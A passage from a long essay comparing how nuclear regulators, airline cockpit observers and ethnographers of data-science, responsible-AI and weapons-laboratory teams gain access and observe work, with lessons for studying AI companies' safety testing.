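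From November 1998 to October 1999, only one inspector was stationed at Davis-Besse. In 1999 the plant received 1,422 hours of inspection, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. For part of the period, the branch chief was also overseeing another plant that was shut down because of safety problems. None of the inspectors interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion. Nearly everyone at the NRC who dealt with Davis-Besse considered it a good performer, so sending people elsewhere seemed reasonable.

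The task force knew the outcome, which makes the clues look more obvious than they were in 1999. It was also part of the agency it was investigating, though it was not lenient. In November 2002 senior managers endorsed all but two of its 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

The Commission has kept resident inspectors but is reducing inspection. When the present system began in 2000, the standard programme took an estimated 2,165 hours a year at each site. In February 2026, Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported a staff proposal that, together with changes made the year before, would cut annual inspection of a typical reactor from 2,018 hours to 1,245. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved it in March. Two residents will stay at each operating plant and do more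 targeted inspections, while regional teams will visit less.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "reflect the high levels of industry safety performance", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The industry's record is good, but the NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention for much the same reason. The changes also affect the inspections of how well plants find and fix their own problems, and one such inspection passed over the deposits at Davis-Besse in 2001.

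### What each kind of observer can see and do

Airlines give up the power to punish a crew so that observers can see how pilots normally fly. An observer who sees a pilot break a rule writes it down and speaks up only if there is a safety concern. The results belong to the airline, which may ignore them. ICAO recommends telling the regulator about an audit partly as a courtesy, and outsiders see comparisons only between unnamed airlines. NRC inspectors write about a named plant, and the agency can cite violations or order a shutdown. In late 2001, the NRC began preparing an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of the year because the company wanted to postpone a check of the nozzles. It then accepted the company's case for running until 16 February.

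Removing names protects pilots best at an airline with hundreds of crews. It would protect staff much less at an AI company with a single team testing for biological risks, because colleagues could easily identify them. Proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies are closer to the nuclear model, in which the observer works for someone with authority over the host.

The two systems also sample differently. ICAO considers about 50 randomly selected crews enough for a large fleet. If 30% of those crews made a mistake, the true figure for the fleet would probably lie between about 17% and 43%, which is precise enough to identify a common problem. But a mistake that happens on one flight in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 flights. Because crews can refuse to be observed, the sample is not fully random, though Klinect and colleagues report that few refuse.

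A resident inspector watches one plant for years and so, unlike a cockpit observer, can notice slow changes. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors noticed that the filters clogged faster and changed colour over several months. But workers at a typical plant report thousands of problems a year, so inspectors have to choose which to pursue, and they choose partly based on what they already believe about the plant.

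Reactivity is a different problem in each system. Pilots have a stranger behind them for a few hours and may fly more carefully than usual, although they still made many errors in front of observers, some apparently deliberate. Plant workers see the resident inspector every day and presumably get used to being observed. The greater risk at plants is that the company influences what the regulator sees. In autumn 2001, FirstEnergy's staff showed NRC officials still images of clean nozzles. The officials said nobody had shown them video of the heavy red-brown deposits near the centre of the head. A former manager agreed he had not shown them the 2000 cleaning video, but said he had told them some deposits remained.

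Neither system is ethnography in the full sense. The cockpit observer does not stay long enough, and the inspector stays for years but mostly follows set procedures and looks for violations. With standard forms and procedures, though, an airline can train a new observer in a week, compare 1996 with 1998, and combine the work of a dozen people, which is much harder to do with ethnographers' notebooks.

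Details can disappear when someone condenses an observation to fit a form. The NRC kept a running list of issues at each plant, which NRC managers used to judge the plant's performance. Staff copied only two items into the list from the five Davis-Besse reports that discussed the leakage. Both items praised the plant's efforts without mentioning the iron oxide or its unknown source. On another occasion, an inspector had to prompt the plant to look under a valve's insulation for corrosion, and workers found a second leak there. The summary of the inspection report credited the plant with good work and left out the prompting.

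Cockpit observers write a narrative alongside the codes, so an analyst can check what a code stands for. The NRC team that reviewed Davis-Besse in 2001 could have done something similar, but it chose its cases from a list of one-line descriptions. The entry for the deposits read, "Inspection of the reactor flange indicated boric acid leakage from the weep holes." The full report included the colour and the 15 gallons, but the team did not select that report.

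## Fieldwork on data science and responsible AI teams in companies

Cockpit observers and resident inspectors can usually check a manual or a regulation to see what counts as a mistake. People who build AI products often have to decide for themselves what a good result is, and may change their minds halfway through a project. Samir Passi, an information scientist then at Cornell University, watched this happen from June to November 2017 as a working member of a company's data science team.

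### A data scientist who took field notes

The company was a large American e-commerce and media business that owned more than a hundred smaller firms. Passi applied for a job as a data scientist, passed the technical interviews, and explained from the start that the main purpose was research. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes the terms agreed with the company. Employees could refuse to take part, or could appear in the field notes but decline an interview. The company could put some data off limits, but only the researchers would analyse the rest. Passi also promised not to copy datasets or code. The six months of fieldwork produced more than 400 pages of field notes and over 50 interviews.

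The job let Passi attend ordinary project meetings, and after about two months Passi was leading two projects (neither appears in the published papers). Being an employee also affected what people said. The other data scientists were surprised when Passi asked them to explain things a colleague obviously knew. Managers and analysts on the business side, who used the team's results, saw Passi as one of the data scientists and hesitated to criticise the team. Some instead said things like "your team did its best", and Passi had to assure them that their criticism would not reach the team or its managers.

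### How a good lead became a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one project from this fieldwork. (The two papers use different pseudonyms, but the dates, the project and several quotations match, so they should count as evidence from one company.) A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A manager there wanted to use data science to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

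The staff first had to agree on what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining it as someone whose purchase a dealer would finance. Because dealers have different rules, the data scientists planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve financing. They needed records of dealers' past decisions to do this, but few dealers shared them.

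The subsidiary had credit scores for about 100,000 people, a tenth of the total, but only as ranges. Its suppliers used different ranges, so a score of 490 might fall in 476–525 or in 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. According to market research and industry talk, applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The task then became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

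That didn't work either, because too many people were in the 476–525 range and the models did little better than chance. Free tax statistics didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit agency Experian, but couldn't tell whether it was useful without paying for it. The company halted the project two months later. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, which was a problem only because of how the team had come to define a good lead.

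The choice of target also mattered to the borrowers. The matching plan would have given nearly everyone a chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people unlike their usual customers, but applicants below 500 would not have reached any dealer, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not think either plan was clearly fairer. The staff never explicitly debated which was fairer. They changed the target because data were missing, inconsistent or expensive, and each change looked like a technical matter.

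An interviewer who asked these people about fairness would probably have heard some sensible opinions, but might not have learned that a conversation about overlapping credit ranges would have determined who could get a loan if the model had been used. It never was, so Passi and Barocas's account of its effects on borrowers is based on their reasoning, not on Passi's observations.

### Trusting a model that is usually wrong

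Passi and Jackson describe another project, for a subsidiary that wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. The team had two models with "accuracy" of about 20% and 30%, by which they meant the share of flagged customers who canceled. The director of data science was disappointed with both.

The scores never improved, but the disappointment faded. The data scientists argued that human behaviour is very hard to predict and that a few correct warnings were better than none. They also stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to leave and instead ranked them by probability, which the director said would "deemphasize the 30%". A ranking is more useful to someone who can only call a few customers. But whether 30% is a good result depends on how many customers cancel overall. If 5% do, a list that is right 30% of the time is six times better than picking names at random, and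 if 25% do, it is barely better. Nobody makes this comparison in the discussions that Passi and Jackson quote.

The team then presented the results to two business analysts, with a list of the factors that mattered most in the models. Within minutes both analysts called the results useful. The models' performance came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody checked any customer's account. The analysts liked the list because it matched what they already believed. When one of them asked why a factor the firm considered important was missing from the top ten, the project manager suggested that the firm already gave it so much attention that it no longer predicted cancellations. This may have been true, but if staff treat every match as confirmation and every mismatch as a discovery, nothing on the list can count as evidence against the model. Staff did not always interpret results in a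 model's favor. In another project, business staff rejected a model because its results only repeated what they already knew.

The two sides also disagreed about which errors to accept. The subsidiary's chief technology officer wanted to catch every customer who might leave, even if staff then contacted many who were staying. The data scientists had tuned the models to avoid flagging contented customers, which generally means missing more of those who leave. How a company tunes a test for dangerous behaviour likewise determines whether it gets more false alarms or misses more dangers.

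Passi and Jackson also report, as Passi and Barocas do not, that the data scientist on the car-loan project raised the model's score to 76% by deleting everyone in the 476–525 range, much as Liu and colleagues had dropped the photographs on which their labellers disagreed. The business team was unimpressed with the figure, couldn't follow the explanation of how the model worked, and refused even a trial.

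Someone reading the company's files later would have had trouble reconstructing this, because the team documented its code carefully but paid much less attention to recording why it had chosen a model or removed data. Passi tried to fix this by introducing records of such decisions, which was useful to the company but also changed the practice Passi was there to study.

### People hired to raise ethical questions

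Nobody in these two projects seems to have had the job of asking about fairness. Large technology companies were hiring people for such jobs by then, partly in response to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls these employees ethics owners, because in corporate language someone "owns" a project if they are responsible for it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) studied people in similar jobs a few years later.

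| Study | Interviews | Where the people worked | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, with staff who were responsible for ethics or had made it their cause | Companies with over 1,000 employees and large offices in California | Meetings of ethics owners, among other fieldwork |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, mostly with current or former ethics staff | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | About 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 |
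| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, from February to July 2023 | Eight companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees | None |

These studies' findings about product launches come from interviews. Metcalf and colleagues also attended meetings, where the ethics owners nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into the annual reviews that decide people's careers. They needed one because their colleagues were promoted for revenue, launches and clicks.

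Metcalf and colleagues think the industry may absorb ethics into its existing beliefs that talent rises by merit, that technology can solve most problems, and that markets should decide. Moss and Metcalf (2020) add in *Ethics Owners* that ethical harms are difficult for technology companies to address in practice because they depend on the particular setting, while the companies are good at solutions that work everywhere.

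### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

According to Ali and colleagues, few people openly opposed the ethics staff. Engineers were friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money and had a launch date to meet. They often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious recommendation would mean a delay. Some ethics staff therefore avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

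Metrics caused trouble in two ways. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing how well a model worked for different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Ethics staff also had to justify their own proposals in numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement was supposed to find proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. The intern never saw such proof, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand for proof on the night before the Challenger launch.

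Companies also reorganised their teams constantly, in keeping with a style of software development that favours short tasks and quick changes of direction. The same intern had three bosses in three months. For staff with little formal authority, a reorganisation could wipe out the personal relationships they relied on to get anything done.

Ali and colleagues see these problems as decoupling, which organisation theory divides into two kinds. A company may announce ethics reviews and not hold them, so that practice departs from policy, or it may hold every review and still build the same products, so that the means no longer serve the end. They expect the second kind in AI companies, because the results of ethics work are hard to measure and the demand for it comes from outside. As a rough check, they asked ten product managers they knew at large firms whether they had heard of a responsible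 AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

That suggests isolation, but six acquaintances are not much evidence, and the interviews can't show that reviews left products unchanged. They are better evidence of how the work felt. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. A woman of colour said that people who had faced discrimination were often the most committed to the work. Many interviewees thought these people also faced greater risks when they spoke up.

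### Reviews before release

A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required impact assessments. Ahlawat and colleagues found more developed systems in 2023. At the companies with the most established programmes, a product had to pass an ethics review before release, just as it had to pass privacy and security reviews. Staff described senior leaders who read the documents closely and questioned figures that looked cherry-picked.

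Even there, the ethics staff had much more say in measuring problems than in fixing them. A scientist at a company with a well-defined release process joined a major project three months before launch and was told, in effect, that the findings would not change the launch date. On one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team considered the feature too attractive to limit, so it kept the feature and accepted stricter rules elsewhere.

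One ethics team needed to test a product but had no access to a version that behaved like the one customers would use, so it had to write its own programs to collect the product's answers. Other ethics staff did not know when a product was due for release because the company kept the date secret.

The most effective arguments were that the law required a change, that the change would improve the product, or that it would end a public embarrassment. One participant said that a requirement from a single company lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives. A harm that was legal, affected few users and had not reached the newspapers was unlikely to get attention. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

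The interviews included only people in the United States who did applied work on products, and left out legal and policy staff. A lawyer who had blocked a release might describe the same company differently. The interviews also took place during a period of layoffs, and several participants lost their jobs before or after taking part.

### What newer studies report

Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates of responsible AI ("RAI"), 16 of them at one large technology company. The paper does not name the company, but two of its authors worked there and list Microsoft as their affiliation. One of them, Passi, was now interviewing colleagues instead of observing them. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six more did formal work on it as volunteers, and the other eight raised it when the occasion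 arose.

Some of these advocates had more formal backing than most of the people Ali and colleagues had interviewed. They could point to written policies, and one said that products now had to meet a review committee's minimum standard or "you cannot ship". But the policies did not cover how to meet the standard for a particular product, so advocates still had to persuade each team. They told Duran and colleagues that this was exhausting, that it rarely counted towards their careers, and that executives praised the work without funding it. These complaints resemble those from 2022 and 2023. The studies drew on different people, so they cannot show how much the industry has changed.

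Duran and colleagues list 14 ways that advocates tried to persuade others, two of which would complicate studying the work through documents. Some advocates deliberately avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about user experience, so a search for the term would miss what they achieved. Others applied the term to decisions that teams had already made, as when one told a team that its choice not to run AI on confidential emails was a responsible AI measure. A company's records could therefore contain too few responsible AI measures or too many, and someone would need to have followed the decisions to know which.

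Because the interviewers were insiders, participants were probably franker with them than they would have been with strangers. The paper includes one participant's obscene remark about how little top executives cared, so the authors did not suppress all criticism. But they depended on the industry they described, and they interviewed only advocates. They did not test whether the 14 strategies worked.

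Deadlines and profits may not fully explain why ethical concerns get lost. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026 about AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They worked in policing, business, research and survivor support, and generally shared a strong commitment to the cause. Even so, some ethical concerns never made it into the systems, or only in a weaker form.

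Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that a concern has to get through four stages: someone has to notice it, judge it important, be able to act on it, and build the response into the software or the rules for using it. Profession and workplace affect every stage. An investigator may look first for evidence of a crime, and a support worker for possible harm to the victim. They also argue that choices about data are ethical choices. Earlier research had found that features of escort adverts which developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in adverts for consensual sex work, so someone who picks such a feature because it is easy to detect is also deciding who might come under suspicion.

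This fits the car-loan project better than an explanation based on deadlines alone, since people there never raised fairness, and nobody seems to have suppressed a concern about it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on interviews, which could have missed such a silence, but interviewing people from several professions helps, because those in one may notice what those in another miss.

### From fairness to catastrophic risk

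None of these studies is about a team that tests whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, although several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed worked on generative AI. The findings about how testing is done carry over best. Nobody can measure directly whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so testers need a substitute, such as a set of questions or a trial with novices. They may choose it because the data are available and later forget that it was a substitute, as in the car-loan project. Testers of any kind also need to work on the version that customers will get.

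Findings about authority apply less well to catastrophic-risk teams at frontier AI companies. These companies have published capability thresholds, whereas ethics staff often had no threshold to offer when engineers asked for one. Published thresholds should make a catastrophic-risk team harder to ignore, unless managers instead dispute whether the model has reached them. The low priority that Deng and colleagues found throughout their review of responsible AI may not apply to such a team at all, and interviews with ethics staff can't show whether it does.

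Two of the arguments that helped ethics staff would also be weaker for a team working on catastrophic risk. Ethics staff could often say that a fairer product was a better one, but a model that knows more virology may be both more useful to customers and more dangerous. Ethics staff also gained influence during public scandals, when a harm was already visible, while a catastrophic risk team has to persuade people before that happens.

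## Getting into closed organisations: a weapons laboratory and the AI industry

Passi was able to observe a company's data scientists by passing their job interviews, and Wu also connects coding skill with access. Few social scientists could join a team that tests AI models for catastrophic risks this way, and the company would have stronger reasons to keep them out. Anthropologists have discussed how to study closed organisations since at least 1972, when Laura Nader published "Up the Anthropologist" in the collection *Reinventing Anthropology*. Nader urged colleagues to "study up", meaning to study the powerful institutions of their own society.

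Anthropologists had uncovered secrets before, but usually those of people less powerful than themselves. González (2012) gives the example of James Mooney, who collected the sacred formulas of Cherokee shamans for the US government in the 1880s. One shaman refused to share his until Mooney told him that medicine men elsewhere were already sharing theirs with officials. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson has pointed out that people in a small village were unlikely to tell a visiting anthropologist to leave because they were on private property.

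Nader suggested three substitutes for participant observation: reading documents, interviewing people, and paying attention to how members of the organisation treat the researcher. The third can be informative even when the organisation refuses access, since the researcher still learns who refused and what reason they gave.

When González began studying the Human Terrain System, a Pentagon programme that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan, hardly anyone at the Department of Defense would discuss it with him, so he relied mostly on documents. He learned of one of its software tools from budget reports to Congress and of some of its designers' plans from an army journal. The programme's website described it as a humanitarian effort that saved lives, but a Pentagon official wrote in slides from 2007 that mapping the human terrain "enables the entire kill chain".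 González could compare these documents without anyone's permission, but the comparison showed him only how officials described the programme to different audiences, not what the teams did each day.

In 1997, after years of working around the closed parts of a nuclear weapons laboratory, Gusterson wrote that anthropologists who study up might have to abandon participant observation, or at least rely on it less. Rubinstein (1998), in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, describes Gusterson's alternative, "polymorphous engagement", as research at several sites, some of it virtual.

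### Gusterson at Livermore

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is one of two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Gusterson was campaigning against the arms race in the 1980s when he had to debate a Livermore weapons designer at a high school. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, reports that Gusterson was shocked to find he liked the man. Gusterson gave up his plan to do fieldwork in Africa and moved to the town of Livermore in 1987.

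Gusterson's first contact was the father of a Stanford undergraduate, a weapons designer who had escaped from North Korea. Gusterson visited him one evening, intending only to ask whether the research was feasible. The man asked whether Gusterson had brought a notebook, then talked about his life for three hours. He later introduced Gusterson to colleagues, and Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed to suggest other people.

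Gusterson could not follow these people into their classified work, so he spent time with them outside it. He told Caldicott (2012) that over two years he lived in three houses with people who worked at the laboratory, went to church every Sunday, ate lunch in the laboratory's cafeteria, and joined its singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He always told people who he was and what he was doing. As an Englishman at a top-secret site, he expected a hard time and was startled when people accepted him. He eventually taped more than 100 interviews with nuclear weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002).

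Gusterson's book on this fieldwork, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), is largely about how the scientists reconciled themselves to their work. Many were liberals and some had protested against the Vietnam War, though Gusterson had expected conservative anti-communists. About three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians. One scientist, convinced that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons, told him that it would be immoral to work on conventional ones because armies actually used those. Others talked more about the excellent equipment and the fascination of the physics.

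Nuclear tests seem to have strengthened the weapons scientists' confidence. A leading designer might prepare for 18 months, then watch the instruments in a control room as the bomb went off under the Nevada desert. An explosion of the predicted strength meant that the designer had understood the physics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) summarises Gusterson's argument that successful tests convinced the scientists that competent people could control nuclear weapons. They extended this confidence to the politics of deterrence, which they could not test. Gusterson may have read too much into the tests, and he conceded to Dreifus that scientists also just like doing experiments. But a team at an AI company that had run a difficult evaluation well could easily come to trust the model, in the same way, in situations the evaluation did not cover.

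The scientists rarely talked about killing. They called a bomb a "device", and most mentioned its possible victims only in passing. Most also did not know that the United States had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate an end to the arms race. When one designer flatly denied this, Gusterson was so angry that he went home and posted him a copy of the treaty.

### What he could not see

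Because Gusterson could not get past the secrecy, he studied its effects. In a passage reproduced in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, he argues that secrecy set the scientists apart as an elite, made them loyal to the group, and gave them a sense of being watched, which they could internalise. Some avoided anything that might look suspicious, such as a meeting of peace activists. One woman learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that scientists who wanted to leave might be unable to show another employer all they had done.

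Yee (1998) remarks in *Nuclear Rites*, a review of the book, that because of the secrecy it relies on interviews and not on participant observation. This is a little unfair, since Gusterson joined two sports teams, but it is right about the weapons work. He depended on designers' descriptions of that work, so he was poorly placed to judge whether they did it well. The LASG page also quotes a young Los Alamos designer from a 1990 book by Debra Rosenthal. He complained that nobody reviewed his group's work, and that people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. A researcher who lived in the town and went to church with the designers could have heard this complaint but could not have checked it.

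Gusterson heard doubts that scientists were reluctant to voice in public. During his fieldwork, the laboratory insisted that it had to keep testing to be sure old weapons still worked, and only one of its scientists, Ray Kidder, publicly disagreed. The government halted testing in 1992, and Gusterson later interviewed ten people who had attended a meeting about it in Washington in 1993. Their accounts differed, he writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, but all agreed that the meeting went badly for the directors of the weapons laboratories. On the second day, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. Within a decade, Livermore's staff had come to believe they could do without testing.

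The laboratory's main product had been nuclear tests, so its earlier technical judgment had suited its interests. The staff may still have been sincere both times, because the government had meanwhile paid for powerful lasers and supercomputers to replace the tests. Gusterson could describe the reversal, but he did not feel qualified to say whether the physicists were right about the weapons.

At least one anthropologist got further inside. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) draws on six years of participant observation, beginning in 1997, at Los Alamos, the other design laboratory. Weapons engineers there joked that they were dinosaurs, and a senior engineer worried that younger staff might not be able to carry out a test if asked. These remarks are much closer to evidence of how well people could do their jobs. But Sandia, a sister laboratory, issued the paper, so it cannot be treated as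 an outsider's work. The paper also describes such research as rare, partly because secretive institutions are hard to enter and the work is hard to fund.

MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who had written a book about another weapons site, complained that Gusterson understood the scientists but would not say whether they were right. Gusterson did at least publish other people's judgments, ending the book with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people in it, including laboratory workers, church leaders and anti-nuclear activists.

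Gusterson himself had changed. He told Dreifus that he used to have bad dreams about nuclear war, and that he lost them as he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. He thinks an anthropologist who comes back unchanged has not done the fieldwork properly. That may be so, but a reader would want to know whether he had learned something reassuring about the weapons or had merely got used to them. (The Cold War also ended during those years, which must have helped other people sleep too.)

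### Scheuerman's four obstacles

*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) describes trying to study people who build commercial AI. It draws on five years of research, including three studies done from outside the companies, with 86 participants and over 400 hours of interviews and observation. Scheuerman also worked inside companies through collaborations and temporary contracts. Much of this research concerned computer vision and the people who label data, and none of it seems to have taken place in a frontier company's safety team.

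Scheuerman had trouble even finding people to interview. Appeals on Twitter and on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology workers, brought mainly criticism and suspicion. Engineers were harder to find online than researchers or executives, and contract workers were often not allowed to say which company they worked for. Personal introductions worked best, and a company email address also helped during one project. Scheuerman searched LinkedIn for engineers, hired freelance data labellers on Upwork to interview them, and gained access to a company that produces training data through an acquaintance from a workshop. Recruiting for a single study took about a year, and Scheuerman put much other work on hold for a couple of years while making contacts. Recruiting this way limits the sample to people the researcher happens to be able to reach.

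Many of those people were afraid of their non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that require employees to keep company information secret. One woman had left her company over ethical concerns and had never spoken about her time there. "The NDA is really the fear," she told Scheuerman. Others agreed to an interview and then withdrew when a new controversy broke out at their company. Some expected academics, like journalists, to be looking for a scandalous headline, and would have felt safer if Scheuerman had signed an NDA too.

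Scheuerman reassured them by explaining at the start how the research would protect their identities and that it was about their work practices, not scandals. This is sensible, but a researcher who studies safety should word such a promise carefully, because an ordinary work practice may turn out to be scandalous.

Scheuerman also signed several non-disclosure agreements to get inside companies. For one study, the internal team permitted and guided publication, but the company later took away access to the data. Scheuerman therefore advises researchers to write up their results quickly, or to make anonymised notes if they cannot keep copies of the data. Such papers usually leave out the company's name, which Scheuerman accepts as necessary to publish anything. The omission does little harm when dozens of companies do similar work. But there are so few frontier AI companies that readers could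 guess the name unless the paper said too little about the setting for them to judge the findings.

Staff also had little reason to help. Their employers judged them on products, so an hour with an academic did nothing for their careers. Well-paid employees do not need a participation fee, and some companies forbid them to accept one, though payment did work with contract workers. Scheuerman suggests offering to write a short report with participants or give a talk to their team, so that they can present the collaboration to their managers as useful. An executive at a small company complained that academics wanted the company to change its practice to fit their research. He had a point, but a researcher who adapts too far may end up working for the company. Scheuerman once did a study for a company on how people's identities matter in computer vision, but had no permission to publish it,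 and colleagues there had no incentive to help.

The hardest obstacles were the companies' contracts and internal reviews. At one large company, even Scheuerman's colleagues who worked there could not arrange interviews with its data labellers, because the labellers' contracts did not allow anyone to contact them individually. Employees also refused to introduce Scheuerman to customers. Lawyers, ethics reviewers and communications staff could block a study before it began or a paper before it was published.

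Scheuerman and colleagues planned a laboratory study of how content moderators react physically to the material they see. The moderators' employer refused because it worried that knowing the results might make it legally liable, and that a leak would be especially damaging while newspapers were reporting on moderators' wellbeing. It later approved a version with interviews, surveys and a card-sorting exercise.

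Scheuerman admits to finding no direct way around such refusals. The paper's advice is to change the question or study similar people elsewhere, as Scheuerman did with the data company and the freelancers. Both can lead to useful research, but readers of the moderator study would have no reason to suspect that the company had turned down a more revealing study unless the researchers told them. An AI company could likewise welcome interviews about its safety culture but refuse to let anyone count how often managers overruled the testers.

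### Five ways in

A researcher might enter an AI company as an employee, intern, contractor or invited visitor, or study it from outside. Scheuerman's experience covers the contractor and outsider routes. Terms for the other routes vary between companies, and the table's terms for interns are estimated from ordinary employment practice.

| Route | What the researcher can see | What they can publish | What they can lose |
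|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Daily work and informal talk, except on projects restricted to a few people | What company reviewers approve, unless the employee has agreed other terms in advance, as Passi did | Job, shares and colleagues' trust |
| Intern | One team, usually for a few months | Often a joint paper with the team, after review | A job offer or reference, and access to the data |
| Contractor or research partner | The people and data that the contract covers | What the contract and the reviewers allow | The data or the whole study, as happened to Scheuerman |
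| Invited visitor | The meetings and people the host chooses | Anything not ruled out by the terms of the visit | The next invitation |
| Outsider | Public documents, life outside work, and people willing to talk | Almost anything that does not expose informants or break the law | Informants, who may lose their jobs for talking |

Outsiders have the most freedom to publish, but other people bear much of the risk. After Livermore, Gusterson interviewed nuclear weapons scientists in Russia in the mid-1990s. UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists* summarises a later commentary in which he admits that he had not thought through the dangers to them or to himself.

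Combining routes of access can help, though it does not remove the risk of capture. An employee who keeps field notes could, with the employer's permission, show drafts to an outside colleague who has signed no agreement with the employer. An outsider could interview former staff to check what a visitor saw.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A rival could save months of work by learning how a model was trained. Each additional person with access to internal systems is someone a thief or a foreign intelligence service might trick or bribe. Employees did not agree to be studied when they took their jobs, and if one person in a meeting of eight refuses to take part, the observer may have to leave out most of the discussion. Customers also expect a company to keep their business private.

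Safety research adds a problem that Scheuerman did not face. If testers found a way to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, an ethnographer who described their work as fully as Latour described the hormone tests might be publishing instructions. Gusterson's book is some evidence that fieldwork can still be done, because he explained how bomb designers thought without explaining how to build a bomb. But readers would have needed the details he left out to judge the designers' technical work. A safety researcher would often have to choose between leaving out such details and giving readers enough to judge the work.

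Scheuerman proposes that researchers and companies agree on exceptions to a non-disclosure agreement before anyone signs it, and that reviewers protect trade secrets and the company's identity without suppressing critical findings. This would be a clear improvement, but the parties would also have to agree on who decides which details are too dangerous to publish. The company's staff know best which details are dangerous, but they may be tempted to call embarrassing passages dangerous too. An outside reviewer with the right technical knowledge and no stake in the company's reputation could decide disputed passages.

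### Staff who want to speak out

Some employees have faced restrictions that no concern about pathogens could justify. A non-disparagement agreement bars a person from criticising a company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one. According to her account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it barred them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

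Within days OpenAI said it would not take back these shares, removed the clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it unless the promise had been mutual. Former employees still had to protect confidential information. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

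Legislators have since closed part of this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors, trainees and, under certain conditions, people who go public.

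These laws will probably help someone who has discovered a serious danger or a breach of the rules, but they do much less for an employee who wants to tell an ethnographer about an ordinary week. A fieldworker mostly wants to know things that no one would report to an attorney general, such as who stayed quiet in a meeting or how a team explained away an odd result, and these may still be confidential.

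## What fieldworkers have learned about frontier AI safety from outside the companies

Gusterson got to know bomb designers by living among them outside the laboratory fence. A few researchers and journalists have approached frontier AI in much the same way, by studying the forums where safety researchers publish, going to a desert festival with AI developers, and talking to company staff off the record. Their best evidence is about what people in and around the companies believe and how those beliefs spread.

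### Following the grants

In spring 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how the field that calls itself AI safety had become so influential. They started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt later that year, Ahmed explained in a podcast interview (Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*). *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed 2023) describes how they identified the research, fellowships and institutions that donors were paying for, then analysed what these produced. They also read the field's founding texts, and Ahmed attended a talk by a computer scientist on leave at Anthropic.

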